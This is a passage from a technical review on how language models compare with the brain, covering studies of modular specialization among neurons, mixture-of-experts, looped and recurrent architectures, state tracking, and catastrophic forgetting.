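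This is strong evidence that an adult can reason without the language network. It doesn't show that reasoning can develop without language, because these patients learned to calculate and play chess before their strokes. Children who get access to language late are also late to develop social reasoning. A language model learns nearly everything from text, so how an ability develops matters at least as much as where it ends up.

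### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known application of these findings to language models. It distinguishes formal competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is using language to do things in the world. A speaker who says "The keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet are on the table" needs formal competence to make "are" agree with "keys" across the six words in between. The listener needs functional competence to work out whether the keys are still there after someone has cleared the table. In the brain, formal competence depends on the language network, and functional competence also draws on other networks.

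On this view, people are mistaken when they take a language model's fluent text as a sign of thought, or its reasoning error as a sign that it has not learned the language. Mahowald and colleagues thought that the models of early 2024 had largely mastered the form of English. One network, trained on about as many words as a child hears, scored 86% on the grammar benchmark BLiMP, where people score 89%. Functional competence was uneven and improved less reliably with scale.

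They inferred that a model which uses language as people do would probably need separate mechanisms for language and reasoning. Developers could build these in, for example by connecting a language model to a calculator or a program that keeps track of who believes what. The separation could also emerge in training, if the data and the objective encouraged it. They called building it in "perhaps the most fail-safe path", but wrote that a system with a different structure could in theory behave the same way.

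Some of their examples are now out of date. They cited GPT-3's errors on three-digit addition and GPT-4's on calculations with many digits, but Singh and Strouse showed that part of GPT-4's trouble with addition came from the tokenizer. GPT-6 Astra's score on research-level mathematics largely refutes the claim that language models are weak at formal reasoning. Other examples have held up better. For instance, even the strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested still made false statements of fact. The evidence on social reasoning was already disputed in 2024, when one team reported that models had mastered false-belief stories and another made them score below chance by changing the stories slightly, for example by telling the character where the object really was.

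Even a large model with a high average score on BLiMP can do no better than guessing on some grammatical patterns, so the other half of the contrast also needs qualifying.

The view that predicting the next word would not be enough has held up well. Much of the progress since 2024 has come from reinforcement learning and written reasoning. These methods changed how developers train and run the network, but they did not give it a separate part for reasoning. A model that can run code is the exception, because the computer that runs the code is an external module of the kind Mahowald and colleagues recommended. Any score a model reached with such a tool is partly evidence for their view.

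### 46 tasks in six models

Researchers can test whether a transformer develops separate mechanisms by itself. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, August 2026) is the most extensive test so far. It tested six transformers on 46 tasks: 8 on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 on physical reasoning and 9 on social reasoning. The models came from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families and had between 24 and 123 billion parameters. Their design assigns no part to any kind of task.

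Each task consisted of pairs of slightly different questions with different answers. For example, "Ali just won the competition. How does Ali feel?" was paired with "Ali just lost the competition. How does Ali feel?", which changes the answer from joyful to sad. An arithmetic pair was "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". The models' average scores in the four domains ranged from 81% to 85%. A pair counted only if both answers were right, and guessing would give 25%.

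To find the neurons behind each answer, Han and colleagues used attribution patching. A neuron here is one of the numbers in the middle of a layer's feed-forward part. Its score is

$$\text{score}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's activation at the last token before the answer, and $L$ is the model's preference for the original question's answer over the alternative's. Suppose a neuron has activation 0.9 for "86 + 15" and 0.4 for "86 + 16", and each unit of activation raises the preference for 101 over 102 by 2. Its score is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$. A neuron that reacts the same way to both questions scores zero, and so does one that reacts differently but has no influence on the answer.

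For each task, Han and colleagues added up the scores over all question pairs and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. For every two tasks, they then divided the number of neurons that both tasks used by the number that at least one of them used. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. A clustering program that received only the overlaps sorted the tasks into nearly the same four domains. All six models showed the pattern.

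Attribution patching only estimates a neuron's effect, so Han and colleagues also intervened directly. They took the top neurons for one task, such as subtraction, and overwrote their values while the model did another, such as syllogisms. The new values were those the neurons would have had on the alternative version of the syllogism. If the two tasks share neurons, this should push the model towards the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

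| Neurons from | Loss on tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 tasks and accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. If the four domains were weighted equally, the average would be about 19 points. The result for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

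Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to check whether the questions produced the pattern. GPT-2 did well on the language tasks (77%) but scored only 3% to 9% on the three kinds of reasoning, because it usually gave the same answer to both versions of a question. Its neurons separated language from the reasoning tasks, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. If the four groups had come only from the vocabulary of the questions, GPT-2 should have shown them too.

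### How separate the neurons are

If two tasks each have 2,000 top neurons, a 12.9% overlap means they share about 460 of them, and a 3.0% overlap means about 120. Two random sets of 2,000 neurons from a network of two million would share about two. Tasks from different domains therefore share far fewer top neurons than tasks from the same domain, but many more than chance would produce.

The choice of a 0.1% cutoff also matters, and Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with others. In the table below, the overlaps are averages over the six models, and the accuracy losses, in percentage points, are for Qwen2.5-32B alone.

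| Neurons kept | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Loss, same domain | Loss, different domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

With 5% of the neurons, the overlap within a domain is only 1.4 times the overlap across domains. Some of this narrowing is inevitable because larger selections from the same pool overlap more. But the accuracy losses also spread across domains. The most important neurons for a task are quite specialized, while a much larger group of less important neurons contributes to several kinds of task. Whether this organization counts as modular depends partly on how much of the network has to be specialized.

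The method also cannot detect processing that is the same for both versions of a question. The model has to interpret the sentence about Ali in both versions, so neurons that do this in the same way both times score zero. Han and colleagues use the term "language neurons" for those that determine the choice between "is" and "are", or "himself" and "herself". Their finding that these neurons hardly matter for arithmetic is credible, but it doesn't show that the model reasons without the neurons it uses to interpret text.

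Earlier results suggest that language models don't separate language from reasoning as the brain does. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) used a method from brain research to find units that respond more to 240 sentences than to 240 strings of made-up words. When they disabled the 1% most selective units in ten models, language performance collapsed. Mistral 7B, asked to continue "The quick brown fox", produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Disabling the same number of random units did no such damage. The researchers concluded that the separation between language and thought in the human brain "is not evident in LLMs". But a model in this state can't understand its input, so it can't do any task given in words, whether or not it can still reason. A person with global aphasia can be given a chess problem on a board, but a text-only model can receive it only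 as text.

They then searched for the reasoning and social networks, again with tests from neuroscience. Disabling the units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic had the expected effect in only three of ten models, and disabling the units that responded to stories about false beliefs did so in four. Their models had at most 13 billion parameters, so the separation may develop with size, which would fit Han and colleagues' results. The two studies' results may also differ because of their methods, since comparing hard sums with easy ones picks out different units than comparing two sums with different answers.

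In a 2026 study, Michael Hanna, Yonatan Belinkov and Sandro Pezzelle examined whether models use different circuits for formal and functional tasks, and found a partial separation. They put every kind of reasoning into one group, so their results don't show whether different kinds of reasoning use separate circuits.

The size of the losses also depends on how Han and colleagues overwrote the neurons. Giving a neuron its value from the alternative question feeds the model misleading information, whereas a stroke only takes something away. When they instead set the neurons to zero in Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 to 6.2 points, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 3.7. The losses were still larger within domains than across them. But a model that loses six points when its best arithmetic neurons are set to zero has other neurons that can do most of the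 arithmetic, and these losses are far smaller than the near-total loss of language in global aphasia.

The questions were also short, and the model had to answer immediately. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template with two worked examples, because the models did too badly without them, and some social tasks also shared a template. Similar prompts may activate similar neurons regardless of the reasoning involved, so Han and colleagues measured how similar the prompts were in wording and meaning. Similarity alone recovered the four groups much less well than the neurons did. Tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons after correcting for similarity, but the remaining effect was about a third as large with the strongest measure of meaning as with the weaker ones. Nobody has yet done this analysis on a model that reasons in writing for thousands of tokens, where a single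 problem may mix all four kinds of thinking.

*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) found much less separation in a very different kind of network. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. The study tested whether each expert has its own subject in Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and 128 experts per layer. The researchers picked out six groups of 16 experts that the model used most distinctively, one each for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general knowledge, and recorded their predictions before switching any experts off.

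Only the Arabic group passed every test. Switching it off raised the model's perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49, and raised it much less on other languages. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between.) Switching off the mathematics group lowered accuracy on mathematics by 16 points, or four questions on a 25-question test, but it also lowered accuracy on a general exam by 11 points. Spanish passed on one collection of text and failed on another. The same procedure recovered a known division between languages and tasks in a smaller Qwen model, so it can detect modules when they exist.

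Salomone and colleagues suggest that a language with its own script is easy to separate, while mathematics, code and general reasoning share computations. This is compatible with Han and colleagues' result, since an expert contains thousands of neurons and could include some specialized for each of several subjects. Together, the two results suggest that specialization in language models occurs among scattered neurons much more than among the large parts that engineers design.

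### Whether the division produces the ability

Han and colleagues' study is good evidence against one version of the argument from the brain, that a uniform design cannot develop specialized parts. The models started with random weights and layers of identical design, yet their most important neurons came to divide the work by domain. Anyone who says that transformers reason badly because they lack a division of labour would now have to explain what further division they need.

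Han and colleagues suggest that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems. They compare it with wings, which evolved separately in birds and bats because both had to fly. They propose that modularity arises because it reduces interference. If the same neurons handled arithmetic and social judgment, every improvement in one would disturb the other. A brain might also specialize to save energy, since it can leave most of its neurons quiet, but a language model's training doesn't reward using fewer neurons.

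The comparison with wings is weaker than it looks, because language models and brains aren't fully independent. The models learn from text that human brains produced, and people write about sums, feelings and falling objects in different ways, so some of the division could come from the text. The clustering also compares the models with the researchers' expectations about the brain, not with brain scans. Han and colleagues note that many of the 46 tasks haven't been tested in people.

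Even if the convergence is real, the division may not cause the ability. GPT-2 lacks both, but it is also about 190 times smaller than the smallest of the six models and was trained differently. A network that can't solve physics questions has no physics neurons, so the comparison would come out the same way if specialization were only a by-product of learning the tasks. Among the six large models, more separation doesn't appear to go with more ability. OLMo-2-32B had the sharpest division, with 5.9 times as much overlap within domains as across them, but it did well enough to be included on only 35 of the 46 tasks. Qwen2.5-72B qualified on all 46 with a ratio of 4.1. Six models are too few to settle this, and they qualified on different sets of tasks, but a strong effect of modularity on ability should have been visible.

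To test whether the division has a causal effect, researchers would have to change it and keep everything else the same. They could train two networks of the same size on the same text and penalize one of them whenever tasks from different domains use the same neurons. If the penalized network reasoned better, or learned a new subject with less damage to an old one, that would support the interference explanation. Several teams have tried a cruder version of this experiment by building the modules into the design.

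### Four experts modelled on brain networks

AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to build such separate networks into a transformer, in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*. They took pretrained one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 and made four copies of every layer. Three copies stood for the language, multiple demand and theory of mind networks. The fourth stood for the default mode network, which helps people follow long stories and recall events. They also added a small network, the router, that sends each token to one of the four copies in every layer.

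The copies start out identical, and training makes them differ. The researchers had OpenAI's o1 write step-by-step solutions to reasoning problems and GPT-4o label each sentence with one of the four networks. They trained each copy on the sentences with its label, using 3,055 examples in all. Then they froze the copies and trained the router on the same examples to pick the copies that best predicted the next token. Finally, they trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary instruction examples. After this last stage, the model still sent most tokens of a mathematics problem to the logic copy and most tokens of an emotional message to the social one.

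There were two baselines. One was the original model, given the same training but no copies. The other had copies, but the researchers assigned sentences to them at random, which shows what the extra parameters contribute without specialization. The table gives the average score on a set of reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | No copies | Random assignment | Brain-like assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 37.7 | 37.6 | 38.7 |
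| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 35.8 | 33.6 | 36.3 |

The brain-like model scores between half a point and one point higher than the ordinary model, but it stores four times as many parameters. Retraining a model of this size from a different random start can change its benchmark scores by more than that. For Llama, the brain-like version was also slightly worse on grade-school mathematics problems, at 34.7 against 35.7. The clearest difference is in Llama, where brain-like assignment scored 2.7 points higher than random assignment. This suggests that if a model has to have separate parts, sensible ones are better than arbitrary ones.

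Removing the copy that seemed least relevant to a benchmark raised the averages to 39.2 and 37.4. The researchers chose the copy by intuition, so a user would have to know the type of problem in advance. In the later version, *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), some of the headline results are the best scores from any such removal. This inflates them, although the model with unspecialized copies was scored the same way. The abstract of that version claims only that the specialized model outperforms or matches comparable ones.

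The results on control are stronger. Removing the logic copy caused large losses on mathematics, while removing the social copy did not, so an engineer can tell what a part does and turn it down. This is useful, but it has little to do with whether a failure comes from the architecture. If the lack of brain-like modules had held these models back, adding them should have raised the scores by more than a point.

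### A planner modelled on the prefrontal cortex

In a 2023 paper, Taylor Webb, Shanka Mondal and Ida Momennejad proposed a planner with a different kind of division, based on the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that helps people plan. Researchers attribute distinct jobs to parts of this region, such as noticing conflicts, predicting what an action will lead to, and judging how good a situation is. The planner has a module for each of these jobs, plus modules that split a problem into smaller goals and coordinate the rest. One module suggests a move, another checks that it is legal, a third predicts the new position and a fourth rates it.

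Every module was GPT-4 with different instructions, so the weights and architecture stayed the same. The planner did considerably better than GPT-4 alone at finding routes through a network of rooms and at small Tower of Hanoi puzzles. In later tests it also beat prompting methods that make several calls to the model, such as having copies debate each other. In terms of the five causes, the planner changed the implementation, and its success showed that GPT-4 already had most of the abilities the tasks required but was failing to combine them.

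A model could therefore probably learn to do the combining itself, and this seems to be roughly what happened. A model that writes out its reasoning can propose a move, check it, and go back if it finds a mistake, all in one stream of text. In the Apple team's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to about seven disks without a planner, whereas GPT-4 had trouble with three in Webb and colleagues' tests. The versions of the puzzle differed, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but written reasoning clearly replaced much of what the planner did.

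It did not take over all of it, since the same Claude model failed on longer puzzles, and the system that completed a million steps needed outside software to filter answers and count votes. That software is also a separate module, and it made the system much more reliable, but it doesn't correspond to any part of the brain, and its usefulness doesn't depend on the comparison with the brain.

The evidence so far doesn't show that newer models need brain-like modules to reason. A proper test would compare a 2026 reasoning model with the same model inside a planner, giving both the same token limit and problems hard enough that the model alone often fails. If the planner did much better across several kinds of problem, and a planner with arbitrary roles did not, the first planner's way of dividing the work would matter.

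### How far the brain is a guide

The brain is the one system everybody agrees can reason flexibly, which is the best reason to compare models with it, and such comparisons have been productive. The distinction between formal and functional competence predicted that fluent models could fail at simple reasoning, at a time when many people took fluency as proof of understanding. Models also resemble the brain in ways that nobody designed. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) disrupted layers of a 13-billion-parameter model and gave it two tests that clinicians use with stroke patients, naming pictures and completing sentences. From the model's mistakes, they predicted where a person who made similar mistakes would have brain damage. In about two thirds of the conditions, the prediction matched the actual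 damage in patients with similar errors better than chance.

Fridriksson and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean the model and the brain work the same way. All the patients had damage on the left side, and the predictions covered 24 areas already known to be involved in language. The study therefore supports the idea that language breaks down in similar ways in the model and the brain, but it provides no evidence about reasoning.

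The psychology and neuroscience blogger Neuroskeptic (2026) argues in *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously* that transformers are the best working models of language and reasoning that exist, so neuroscientists should ask whether the brain works in a similar way. Much of the transformer's design looks biologically implausible, and its inventors wanted to translate text, not to imitate a brain. If it succeeds at the same tasks, that suggests there may be more than one way to do them, or that transformers and brains are more alike than they look. Either possibility weakens the case that a model must copy the brain's visible layout.

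The main problem with using the brain as a checklist is that it has many features that intelligence doesn't need. Han and colleagues point out that most people process language on the left, but some do so on the right with no apparent disadvantage. Similarly, most people have two hemispheres, but children who lose one to epilepsy surgery can grow up with close to normal abilities. The separation of language from reasoning is a better candidate for something essential, because almost every healthy adult has it. But even a universal feature could be a solution to physical constraints that human brains share, such as running on about 20 watts and fitting through the birth canal, rather than something intelligence requires.

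A missing brain structure is therefore worth investigating by experiment, but it is weak grounds for predicting that a model will fail. To show that a language model fails because it lacks a separate reasoning network, researchers would need to find a model in which Han and colleagues' method detects no such specialization, add the specialization, and get an improvement that extra parameters or ordinary training don't also produce. On present evidence, large models already have some of this specialization, deliberate attempts to add more have gained about a point, and the largest improvements in reasoning have come from letting the same network write out intermediate steps.

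## Comparing with the brain: persistent state and learning after training

Written reasoning helps a language model because it carries results from one pass through the network into the next. A brain can do this without writing anything down, because its activity at one moment shapes its activity at the next. Experience also keeps changing a brain's connections, whereas a deployed language model has fixed weights. Researchers have blamed both differences for failures of language models.

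### A state that climbs the layers

Mozer and colleagues describe thinking as a state $s$ that each new input $x$ updates:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$$

In a game of twenty questions, $s$ is the set of possibilities still open and $x_t$ is the latest answer. A brain can apply the update $f$ repeatedly with the same neurons, but a transformer has to make each update in a higher layer than the one before, so its number of layers limits how many updates it can make.

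The "bank" conversation is a mild case of this, and Mozer and colleagues note that newer and more powerful models make that error much less often. Either those models have enough layers for a short conversation, or the design wasn't the main cause of the error.

Their other example is a guessing game. The user asks Gemini 3 to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". The fast version of the model answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, which contradicts both earlier answers.

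This error probably has little to do with depth. To stay consistent, the model needs only the smallest guess that got "lower" and the largest that got "higher". It can find both by looking back at the transcript, and this doesn't take more sequential steps as the number of guesses grows. Training is a more likely cause, and Mozer and colleagues suspect that developers have trained some other models on this game.

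The version with written reasoning privately picked 42 and correctly answered "lower" when the user guessed 60. When the user then guessed 42, it answered "lower" again. According to Mozer and colleagues, the number 42 was still in the model's input, which would mean the model failed to look it up, though there may be a simpler explanation.

### Secrets that the software throws away

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues point out in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) that chat software usually deletes a model's private reasoning after each reply, so a model that picks a secret word there has lost it by the next turn. The researchers found this failure in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

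They also prove that no model can get around it. Suppose the letters guessed so far fit both "planet" and "magnet", and the user now guesses G. The right reply depends on the secret, but a model that sees only the public conversation gets the same input in both cases, so it must go wrong in one of them. (The proof has a loophole. A model that always chose "planet" would never contradict itself.)

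This is an implementation limit, because it comes from the software around the network. Baldelli and colleagues call it an architectural impossibility, but their proof doesn't involve layers or attention. A person who forgot the word would fail in the same way, and so would a recurrent network whose state was reset at every turn.

Their experiment supports this. Four open models each hosted 50 games of Hangman in every condition. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation several times. They asked for the secret word in one copy, and in each of the others asked whether it was a particular word that fitted the clues. A model passed a game if it confirmed its own word and no other. The table gives the percentage of games passed.

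| What the model keeps between turns | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the public conversation | 2 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| All its private reasoning | 94 | 82 | 94 | 98 |
| Short private notes, rewritten every turn | 76 | 98 | 92 | 100 |

The notes usually took fewer than 100 tokens. Four existing memory systems, which store and retrieve parts of the conversation, did no better than the plain model, because the secret was never in the conversation. In a second game, where the model plays a patient with a hidden illness, Qwen3 32B stayed at 20% or below even when it kept all its reasoning. So such games require the model to keep its state, but that is not always enough.

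### Tasks that need no running state

By rereading earlier text, transformers can do many tasks that look like state tracking. In the 1990s, researchers struggled to make recurrent networks retain one piece of information over a long gap, whereas a transformer can look back at it. A transformer can also split a state into parts, so following two characters through a house takes two short chains of updates instead of one long one.

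As Mozer and colleagues point out, one layer can also compute the latest state of some chains of updates directly from the starting state and all the inputs. If someone takes steps to the left and right, for example, the layer adds them up. Other chains, such as the cup shuffles, need a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the chain's length, and a model that is allowed to write out its steps can record the state in the text after each one. The serious cases that remain are long chains that have no shortcut and that the model must follow without writing, and chains whose shortcut the model doesn't learn in training.

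### Where a loop can go

A recurrent design sends information back to a part of the network that has already run. Mozer and colleagues sort these designs by where the information goes and how many tokens the network reads before the information returns.

| Design | What the network feeds back | What it can track without writing |
|---|---|---|
| Looped layers | The output of a block of layers, into the same block | Chains as long as the total number of layer applications |
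| Blockwise recurrence | A summary of one chunk of text, into the next chunk | Any number of chunks, but within a chunk the depth is still the limit |
| Recurrence from token to token | A vector from an upper layer, into a lower layer at the next token | Chains of any length, with an update at every token |
| Latent thoughts | The network's output vector, into its input, several times before the next token | Depends on the design, since some carry a state forward and others don't |
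| State-space models and linear attention | A memory inside each layer, from token to token | Chains of any length, if the memory's formula allows the right kind of update |

Mozer and colleagues object that looped layers only postpone the problem, since the state still climbs. That is true if the number of loops is fixed, but Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, let that number grow with the problem. They repeated the middle eight of Qwen2.5-0.5B's 24 layers and tested the model on the five-cup shuffle, with swaps of two items at a time. During training, which used at most 32 swaps, the network had to give the positions after one swap at the end of the first loop, after two at the end of the second, and so on. They also rescaled the vectors after every loop so that their size didn't drift.

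With 512 swaps and 512 loops, the model got all five positions right 95.5% of the time, averaged over six training runs. The same model trained to write out the positions after every swap scored 100% at 32 swaps, 35.6% at 64 and 0.8% at 512. Written reasoning could express the solution at any length, but this small model didn't learn a version that worked beyond the training lengths.

In a simpler test with one question per problem, Wang, Hu and colleagues trained ordinary versions with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on problems of up to 16 moves. At 256 moves, these versions averaged 18% to 22%, about the 20% expected from guessing. Looped versions averaged 58% to 81%, and the best looped run at each size scored 100%. The failure persisted in larger models and went away in the best looped runs, so it meets the usual test for an architectural limit, at least up to 7 billion parameters and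 with this training.

But the loop wasn't enough by itself. When the network received feedback only on the final answer, it usually failed at about twice the training length. When Wang, Hu and colleagues removed the rescaling, it failed just as early. The performance of the larger looped models also varied widely between training runs. The method barely helped with deciding whether two points in a network of links are connected, a task that has no natural order of steps.

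Looped models have their own problems. *PAR*'s models lost the right answer within a few extra loops at 512 swaps, so the network also had to learn when to stop. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) reports the same weakness, which it calls overthinking, in looped models that otherwise combined facts at greater depths than they had seen in training. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) traces failures at extreme lengths to internal states that degrade gradually, with almost nothing in the network to correct them. A loop isn't always the only fix. Zhang and colleagues, whose looped network solved the two-hop questions, also greatly improved an ordinary network by giving its upper layers extra training on single facts, fed in as internal vectors.

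An ordinary transformer's stack of different layers can imitate a recurrent network for as many steps as it has layers, but nobody knows whether this does the same job as the brain's recurrence. Earlier researchers had found a "global workspace", a set of internal contents that a system can report and use flexibly, in the middle layers of an ordinary transformer. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) found one in looped transformers too. A network can therefore have at least one feature that brain theorists associate with recurrence without being recurrent.

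### A memory that can swap

State-space models and linear attention keep their memory inside each layer, and the formula for that memory determines whether it can follow the cups. Early versions, including Mamba, scale each stored number separately, so they can't swap two numbers. Theorists have shown that these versions are as limited at state tracking as a transformer.

Gated DeltaNet can mix the stored numbers. It multiplies the memory by a matrix built from the key $k$ of the current token. With $k = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the usual formula and a slightly changed one give

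$$I - kk^{\top} = \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I - 2kk^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If the memory holds 3 and 7, the usual formula turns them into 5 and 5, losing the information about which was which. The changed formula swaps them, giving 7 and 3.

*Olmo Hybrid* tested this on short pieces of code in which variables exchange values. Networks with the factor of two stayed almost perfect at every length, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the code got longer. Without the factor, the recurrent network scored 22% at 128 updates, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Some large hybrid models, including Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, leave the factor out.

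Recurrent networks have the opposite weakness. A purely recurrent network got only 68% right when looking up one entry in a list of 128 bits, where guessing would get 50%. A hybrid with three recurrent layers for each attention layer handled both tasks. It also handled a combined task that neither the purely recurrent nor the attention-only network could do, which was to track swaps among variables and then use the result to look up a bit.

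The Olmo researchers then trained a hybrid with 7 billion parameters and compared it with their transformer of nearly the same size. The hybrid reached the same accuracy on the MMLU exam with 49% fewer training tokens. The reduction is large and the comparison fairly clean, but the result may have little to do with tracking states. Exam questions don't involve long chains of swaps, and in Allen-Zhu's experiments most of Gated DeltaNet's advantage over a simpler design came from passing information between neighbouring words, which the Olmo comparison doesn't control for.

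On RULER, a set of tests with long inputs, the hybrid scored 85.0 and the transformer 70.9 at 64,000 tokens. But the researchers had prepared the two models for long inputs in different ways, and the hybrid scored 76.9 when prepared with the same method as the transformer. Three out of four of the transformer's layers were also limited to the last 4,096 tokens, a choice that Bertsch and colleagues found harmful in some combinations.

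### Why developers don't just make everything recurrent

A transformer trains quickly because it can process all the tokens of a passage at once. Each layer uses only the results of the layers below it, and the actual next token is known in advance. If the bottom layer at each token also used the top layer's result from the previous token, the computer would have to process the tokens one at a time. A passage of 8,192 tokens would then take 8,192 sequential passes instead of one. Mozer and colleagues consider this sequential processing unavoidable for a network that must track any kind of state indefinitely.

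One approximation, *T²MLR* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), feeds a vector from a later middle layer into an earlier one at the next token. In training, the researchers run the middle layers on the whole passage at once, shift the results along by one token, and run the layers again, normally 16 times. A four-layer network of this kind learned to follow up to 32 shuffles while looking up a string for each intermediate result. An ordinary four-layer transformer and an older recurrent network failed, even with more than twice as many training steps. With the pairing method, four layers are enough for only about 16 shuffles, so a deeper ordinary transformer might have done better.

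On ordinary text, the gain was small. At 135 million parameters, the average score on seven benchmarks rose from 42.8 to 44.1. Cai and colleagues also added the connection to an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained it further on mathematics. It solved 39.9% of a set of grade-school problems, compared with 35.8% for the same model given the same extra training without the connection. But the connection made training take two to four times as long, and an ordinary 135-million-parameter transformer given the same training time could perform better.

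Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, reduced this cost. After choosing each word, their network combines that word's embedding $e_t$ with the final vector $h_{t-1}$ from the step before:

$$\text{input}_t = (W^H h_{t-1}) \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, so the word determines how much of each part of the old vector is kept. Training was ordinary for the first three quarters of the run and used two or three passes only after that. The table compares models with a billion parameters after further training on instructions. For the new design, it gives the best result from three ways of running it.

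| Test | Ordinary, 200 billion tokens | Feedback, 200 billion | Ordinary, 400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 62.9 | 67.9 | 68.4 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 42.4 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 37.2 | 45.9 | 44.9 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38.6 | 41.2 | 40.3 |

With the extra passes, the feedback run used about as much compute as ordinary training on 256 billion tokens, yet it roughly matched the model trained on 400 billion. So feedback helped even after accounting for the extra compute, at least at this size. The result is weaker evidence about state tracking, because three passes train the network to carry information over only two words. The feedback stayed stable over hundreds of words, but that doesn't show the network can keep an exact record for that long.

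Another way to avoid sequential training is to leave the weights alone. Mozer and other researchers proposed one such method, called Recirculation, in August 2026. As *Write Back the Δ* (2026) describes it, the method copies a vector from a deep layer of a trained model back to a shallow one, scales it to fit and blends it with the vector already there. *Write Back the Δ* examines whether to copy the whole vector or only what the deeper layers have added.

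### Is written reasoning wasteful?

Mozer and colleagues think a model wastes computation when it tracks a state by writing it down. They write that it is fine to talk to yourself while solving a calculus problem, but odd to have to keep reminding yourself how two characters in a book are related.

Several results suggest that models write more than they need to. Wang, Cai and colleagues found that feedback often shortened a model's reasoning, although the effect shrank after instruction training, perhaps because the training examples came from models without feedback. *INTACT* (2026) adds a small network that replaces the early steps of a frozen model's written reasoning with vectors. In four models, accuracy rose and the text got shorter, though the time saved wasn't always proportional to the reduction in text. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026)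 proves, without relying on any conjecture, that hybrids can need shorter written reasoning than standard transformers.

None of these savings shows that there is anything a model can't do when it has enough room to write. Written steps also have the advantage over vectors that people can read them. *INTACT*'s vectors, for example, can't be read as the steps they replace.

The book example has another weakness. Someone who picks up a novel again after a week still knows how the characters are related because reading changed the connections in their brain, not because a pattern of brain activity lasted all week. The example therefore shows that people go on learning, which is a separate difference from having a recurrent state.

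### Weights that stop changing

A deployed model's weights don't change in response to what users tell it. The model can still learn within a conversation because the text stays in its context window, the input it can take in at once. The window works somewhat like short-term memory, though Gemini 3 Pro's window of about a million tokens can hold several novels word for word. When the conversation ends, the model loses access to anything the software hasn't saved.

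The transformer architecture doesn't prevent further learning. Developers can keep training a finished model, as Berglund and colleagues did with GPT-3, but new training tends to damage old abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989, when they taught a small network to add one to a number and then to add two. The network lost the first skill while learning the second.

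A network with two weights is enough to show why training on a new fact can make a network forget an old one. Its output is $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and with $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ it correctly gives 2 for the input (1, 1). Suppose we then train it only on a new fact, that (1, 0) should give 3. Gradient descent raises $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ unchanged, so the old input now gives 4. The weights 3 and −1 would get both facts right, and training on the two examples in alternation finds them. The network could represent both facts, but it forgot the first because it was trained only on the second. Recurrent networks forget for the same reason, so the problem isn't specific to transformers.

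In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain avoids the problem with two systems. The hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and keeps them separate. It then replays them, partly during sleep, to the cortex, which learns slowly and mixes the new with the old. The effects of hippocampal damage fit this account. After surgeons removed much of his hippocampus in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, but he still remembered his childhood and could learn new motor skills.

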